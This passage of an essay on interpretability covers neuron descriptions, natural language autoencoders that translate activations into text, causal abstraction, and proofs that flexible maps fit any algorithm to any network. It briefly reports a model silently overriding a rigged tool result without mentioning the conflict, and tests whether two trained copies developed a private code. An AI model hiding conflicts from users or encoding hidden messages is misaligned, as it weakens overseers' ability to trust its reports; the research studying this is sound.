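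In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues also describe neurons first by what they do in the computation and only then by how similar the texts that activate them are. They removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, which divide their neurons into groups and use only some groups for each token. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

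The results don't show that larger models are easier to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 2.9 per cent figure comes from a single model, and applies the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, and explaining a prediction requires understanding all of them.

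Another forum reply, by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, concerns the prompts researchers use. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it on unusual prompts. This matters because interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and such behaviour appears on unusual prompts.

A researcher who uses neurons doesn't have to ask whether they are artifacts of an autoencoder. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, and these usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, neurons could have the same problem as the green features, because two neurons might respond to the same texts and promote the same words, yet feed different parts of the network.

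### Knowledge without a component of its own

Smith raises a more basic doubt about whether any list of features could describe everything a model computes, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program might represent the rule for how knights move explicitly, by storing it and consulting it when needed. Or it might represent the rule only tacitly, through many small procedures that together produce legal knight moves without any part that stands for the rule.

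As another example, a program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose one move over another because it led to better positions. The program must record its choice somewhere, but no single state needs to represent why that move is better. If some knowledge in language models works this way, a researcher looking for its content might find only the results of using it.

Smith also argues that explicit representations can't explain everything, because something has to use them. If a model understands "dog" by activating a dog feature, we still have to explain how the rest of the network uses that feature. Adding a second feature to interpret the first raises the same problem, so the explanation eventually has to describe what the network does with a state.

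A feature's role may also vary between contexts. When Smith studied how small language models process relative clauses, some features seemed only to mark a noun as singular or plural. The texts that activated these features most strongly suggested more specific meanings, but the grammar circuit didn't necessarily use those meanings. A single label for such a feature would be either too specific for the circuit or too general for those texts.

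None of this shows how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. The swaps of Texas and France are evidence that models represent at least some content explicitly. But even a complete list of explicit content might leave out knowledge that exists only in how the model processes that content, and for such knowledge, meaning would be hard to distinguish from computation.

### Translating an activation into sentences

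Sparse autoencoders describe activations with a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary text instead. Their method trains two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation of it.
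2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. It contains the model's layers only up to the one the activation came from.
3. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction more accurate. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

If h is the original activation and ĥ its reconstruction, the researchers measure success by the share of variance explained,

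1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. For example, if always guessing h̄ gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the share is 70 per cent.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The summaries describe what a model might be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

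The reward depends on reconstruction, not on whether an explanation is true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

As training progressed, the explanations also became more informative on five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent.

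However, the explanations often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text this way, so the error rate for claims about the model's own processing is unknown.

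Researchers can test whether the model uses an explanation's content by editing the explanation. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but only about half of the attempts produced the new rhyme. The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may also have promoted that word directly.

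Another edit avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers and asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, although the edit added no request for an odd number. The edit therefore seems to have changed a premise rather than the answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

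### What the translation leaves out

A third example shows how an explanation differs from a mechanism. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out 491 and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this and supplied the missing steps. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active at the original problem, and the model later attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

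The verbalizer receives one activation at a time. It can describe what that activation contains, but not which attention heads brought the information there or what later layers will do with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the method currently doesn't reveal the geometry of representations, how they combine across layers, or the algorithms a model implements. They also can't identify which part of an activation led to a particular claim.

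A verbalizer is also a whole language model, so the usual objection to powerful probes is especially serious. It could use an activation to infer something that the model under study never inferred. It may also report content the model doesn't use, because any information in the activation can help the reconstruction. For example, it could report the quotients in the digit study even though the output didn't depend on them.

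In Sonnet 4.5, a very small part of a concept vector had the most effect on which item the model chose. An explanation that captured 80 per cent of an activation could still miss a part that small, so researchers need interventions as well as reconstruction scores.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

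Google DeepMind's team had moved in a similar direction a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and six colleagues describe turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems on which they could measure progress.

We could take the difference in difficulty as evidence that content and computation are separate. If researchers can read what an activation contains without knowing how the model produced it, they seem able to identify the content independently of the computation. The successful edits strengthen this argument because they show that at least some of the translated content affects what the model does.

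But the verbalizer begins as a copy of the model under study, so it isn't independent of the model's computation. It starts with the weights that normally process such activations, and training adapts them to write explanations. The translation may work partly because the copy already has ways of using the content. An inferential role theorist would expect this, and would be more surprised if a verbalizer without similar weights could learn to translate the activations as easily.

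A full mechanistic account also requires more detail than a translation. It has to explain the interactions among many components, including those that work against the answer, whereas a few sentences about rabbits and rhymes can be a useful translation even if some claims are wrong. We would expect the mechanistic account to be harder to produce whether or not the model kept meaning separate from computation.

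The change in priorities also has practical reasons. Lindsey says that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons make readable activations more useful now, but they aren't evidence that mechanisms will stay hard to understand. Only two months earlier, Cammarata had argued that the prospects for understanding mechanisms were far better than researchers had feared.

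Natural language autoencoders could provide more direct evidence about separation if researchers reused their edits. In the experiments with rabbits and rewards, they applied each edit to only one prompt. They could instead change "France" to "China" in one explanation, compute the difference between the two reconstructions, and add that vector to the model's activations on questions about the capital, language and currency. If every answer changed correctly, the same edit would have worked for several computations.

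## An untrained network that passes the test for an algorithm

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inferred what a state represents from what happened when they changed it. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of this kind of reasoning. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes causal tracing, sparse autoencoders, activation steering and many other methods in the theory's terms. But the theory needs a rule for translating activations into content, and if researchers can choose any rule, even a network with random weights can pass the test for an algorithm.

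### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory compares a network with a simpler algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. In the network, the variables are activations. Here is a simplified version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two inner variables:

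B₁ = whether x₁ equals x₂

B₂ = whether x₃ equals x₄

answer = whether B₁ equals B₂

The network has four neurons and an output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|

To compare them, we need a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's. Let B₁ be true when h₁ equals h₂, let B₂ be true when h₃ equals h₄, and let the answer be "yes" when y is 0.

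An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it has for a different input. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is false and B₂ is true, so the algorithm answers "no". The network's neurons are (1, 0, 0, 0) and y is 1, which also means "no". For a second input, (0, 0, 1, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Copying these two values into the first run makes all four neurons and y 0, which changes the network's answer to "yes". The algorithm's answer also changes to "yes" when we set B₁ to true and leave B₂ alone.

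In general, an algorithm A is an abstraction of a network N if

τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on the network, where ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Researchers usually can't test every intervention, so they sample pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

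In a real network, a variable rarely corresponds to a few whole neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to all the activations in a layer. They assign some of the resulting numbers to each variable, exchange those numbers between two inputs, and apply the inverse of φ to recover ordinary activations. If φ is a rotation, this exchanges the contents of a subspace, as Steele and colleagues did with the colour of Anna's cup. A program can search for a suitable φ by gradient descent.

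The choice of map matters even in the small example. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes B₁ and, separately, the final answer directly from the four inputs. No part of it computes B₂. But B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and the answer agree, so a reversible map turns this circuit into the first one, and the two match under corresponding interventions. Whether the second circuit represents B₂ depends on whether we accept that map. Geiger and colleagues warn that if we accept too many maps, we will also accept too many claims about what a system represents. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

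### Any network, any algorithm

Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof permits only interventions with values that arise from actual inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

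1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, if one ignores rounding.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
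5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because only countably many activations can arise in a layer, while a single real number has uncountably many possible values. One can therefore choose φ so that each number it produces is enough to identify the whole input. The number assigned to B₁ then determines whether B₁ is true, because it determines the input.

Suppose we now replace that number with the one from a second input. The place for B₁ then holds one input's serial number and every other place holds another's, a combination that normally no single input produces. The inverse of φ must map this combination to some activation, but nothing so far restricts which one, so we can pick one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to it don't affect the answer, so there are always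 unused activations nearby that work too.

A map like this is a lookup table with an entry for every combination. It contains the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an answer. Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

To find out whether one can, they trained maps for a task called indirect object identification. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, whether the giver was named first. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name. Otherwise, it answers with the first.

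The experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learn to identify an indirect object. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. An untrained model can't do the task, so it can't be using this algorithm to do it.

The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model doesn't meet the fifth assumption. But the proof needs that assumption only for forward passes without an exchange. After an exchange, the map can supply the right answer even if the model couldn't have computed it.

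Powerful probes have the same problem, and interventions avoid it only if the method for making the change can't do the computation itself.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

The theorem relies on extremely complicated maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple maps would leave a single explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

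To find circuits, they first tested every subset of the network's neurons and connections with the rest deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that each circuit's neurons could stand for, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we count only activations above 1.5 as "true", it computes "and". The labels of later neurons have to be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations but leaves many others.

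Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's inner variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates. Language models are much larger and perform many more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in them.

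These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a value can pass through one neuron and then another, in which case both locations are right. Also, a circuit that still works when the rest of the network is removed may not be the one the network normally uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

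It is harder to explain away the existence of two different algorithms that fit equally well, especially for inferential role theories, on which a neuron's content depends on the algorithm it belongs to. On these theories, there may be no fact about whether the neuron means "and" or "or". A referential theorist could look for something outside the network to settle what the neuron means, but it is unclear what that could be for a logic gate.

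### Strong signals and weak ones

We could instead try to infer the computation from the representations. Researchers often do this by looking for the directions along which activations vary most, assuming that a network's most important content accounts for the most variance.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input. One is easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to detect it, and the other is a complicated nonlinear function. The network classifies both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer before the output uses both in the same way, to make a yes-or-no decision. Yet the easy property accounts for over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

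Part of the difference arises because networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training this network on the hard property first made the gap smaller. Hard properties also have several representations that no linear function can convert into one another. For example, a network can compute XOR by drawing its intermediate boundaries in different places, and a mixture of these solutions spreads the signal over many directions.

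The imbalance can mislead researchers who compare networks. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

Both properties still pass the first two of our tests, since a researcher can read them from the activations and changing them changes the output. But the hard one is difficult to find. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions don't solve this by themselves, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same tools that favour strong signals. A strong intervention on one property may also hide another's contribution and make it look irrelevant. A similar mismatch occurs in Claude, where the small J-space part of a concept had most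 of the effect on the answers.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets us compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version that can only add, we encrypt a number from 0 to 99 by adding a secret key and keeping the last two digits. With the keys 45 and 71, the numbers 3 and 4 become 48 and 75. Adding these gives 123, and keeping the last two digits gives 23. To decrypt the result, we subtract both keys, which gives −93, and add 100 to get 7.

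The computer that adds 48 and 75 produces the right sum without any readable trace of 3, 4 or 7. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. Each step has an encrypted counterpart whose output decrypts to the original step's result. Content can therefore play a systematic part in a computation even if no simple probe could find it.

In the toy version, the content also depends on the key. With the keys 40 and 70, the same encrypted numbers stand for 8 and 5, and the result stands for 13, again the correct sum. Someone watching only the encrypted computation couldn't tell whether it was adding 3 and 4 or 8 and 5. Full schemes leave much less freedom to reinterpret the numbers, because they use the same key throughout.

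Nobody has suggested that language models encrypt their activations in this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and that similar inefficiency may push networks towards simpler formats. But homomorphic encryption does show that not every computation requires a readable format, so the readable formats in the cases we have seen are facts about those models.

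### The same outputs from different hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a network has in a case simple enough to solve. Their network has two layers and no nonlinear function, so for an input x its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

and its hidden representation is W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the hidden representation changes but the output doesn't.

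For example, if two inputs have the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂ is (5, 2), the outputs are 5 and 2. The vectors are at right angles, which researchers might take to mean that the network treats the inputs as unrelated. If the second vector is changed to (1, 1) and W₂ to (5, −3), the outputs are still 5 and 2, but the hidden vectors are more similar. Conversely, changing W₂ alone changes the network's function but leaves the hidden vectors the same.

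Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network had learned. They also modified a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The modified network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Trained networks don't normally contain elephants, so something must favour more sensible representations. Braun and colleagues considered three possible pressures. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the hidden layer, because it depends only on what the network does overall. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't restrict it enough either. The extra error from such noise is proportional to

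‖W₂W₁‖²

which depends on the product of the two matrices and not on how the work is divided between them. But if the noise is in the weights, the extra error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs. This does depend on the division. Suppose a single hidden neuron has to produce an output of 6. An activation of 1 and a weight of 6 give 1 + 36 = 37, while an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 give 4 + 9 = 13. The minimum is 12, when both are √6.

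A network that minimizes this error has what Braun and colleagues call a task-specific representation. The training data determine how similar its hidden vectors are to one another, so two such networks trained on the same data can differ only by a rotation or reflection of all their hidden vectors together. Training methods that keep weights small may have a similar effect. This is reassuring for researchers who study similarities between representations, but the exact result applies only to linear networks with two layers. Braun and colleagues' experiments with nonlinear networks agree with it, though those networks were far simpler than a transformer.

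### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia models, linear maps were much better than nonlinear ones at distinguishing algorithms the models used from ones they didn't. As the largest model learned to identify indirect objects, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

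Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer. They trained small networks to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm for this evaluates the two brackets and then combines the results. Another checks whether x₃ equals x₄, separately checks whether either of the other pairs is equal, and then combines the two results. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear maps, the algorithm trained into each network's second layer fitted perfectly, while the other algorithm scored only about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. However, the training had tied each variable to particular neurons, so a linear map was bound to find the variables.

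Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take such results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

The transformer's design gives a reason to use linear maps that doesn't depend on those results. Apart from normalization, every attention head and MLP neuron begins by multiplying the residual stream by fixed weights. A later component could in principle directly use any content that a linear function can extract, while content that takes a nonlinear function to extract needs more processing first. We could therefore call content "represented" when the next component can read it linearly, and count any further processing as computation. In Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours" would be represented, while a disc's colour would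 still need computing.

This gives us a principled line, but where it falls depends on which component reads the content. The same content may be ready for one component and need further processing for another, as with the two formats for August in Llama. The line also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear direction, and still found many explanations that fitted.

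### New inputs, simpler accounts and other networks

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they used different names for the test, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model, which is what would happen if the earlier map were a lookup table of names. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well.

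Testing a map on new inputs of the same kind isn't enough. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, the inputs were lists of random numbers, so the test lists were new, yet nonlinear maps still reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks. A map that works on new names may also fit more than one algorithm. Testing on new inputs is therefore good at exposing maps that memorize, but less good at choosing between explanations that both generalize.

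The France swaps in Claude have an advantage here. Anthropic's researchers didn't fit the vectors to the questions, so the method had little opportunity to learn the answers. Using the same linear change for several questions is also a stricter test than using new examples of one question.

Researchers could also prefer the simplest map or algorithm that fits. In the largest Pythia model, a nonlinear map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, while maps with one or two layers worked that well only later in training. The complexity of the map a researcher needs could therefore measure how much of the computation the map has to supply. But this makes the difference between representing and computing a matter of degree, and researchers haven't agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Research on probes had the same problem, which control tasks didn't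 resolve.

Simplicity couldn't single out one explanation either in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a model could likewise be useful if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That would be enough for many practical purposes, but some questions about what a model represents would have no single answer.

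Finally, researchers can compare networks by their interpretations instead of their activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts the circuit, and calls it faithful if the model's output stays within a chosen distance of the circuit's. Two networks with very different hidden vectors could then share an interpretation, which fits Braun and colleagues' result that similar functions don't require similar representations.

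An interpretation shared by separately trained networks would be less likely to be an accident of one network's weights. But if the maps are unrestricted, the theorem implies that any two networks that solve a task and meet the theorem's other assumptions share every algorithm for that task. Researchers therefore have to limit the maps before comparing networks, and linear maps or tests on new inputs are still the best ways to do that. Even then, a shared interpretation may cover only the easiest part of what the networks compute, since the networks Lampinen and colleagues studied were most alike in their easy properties.
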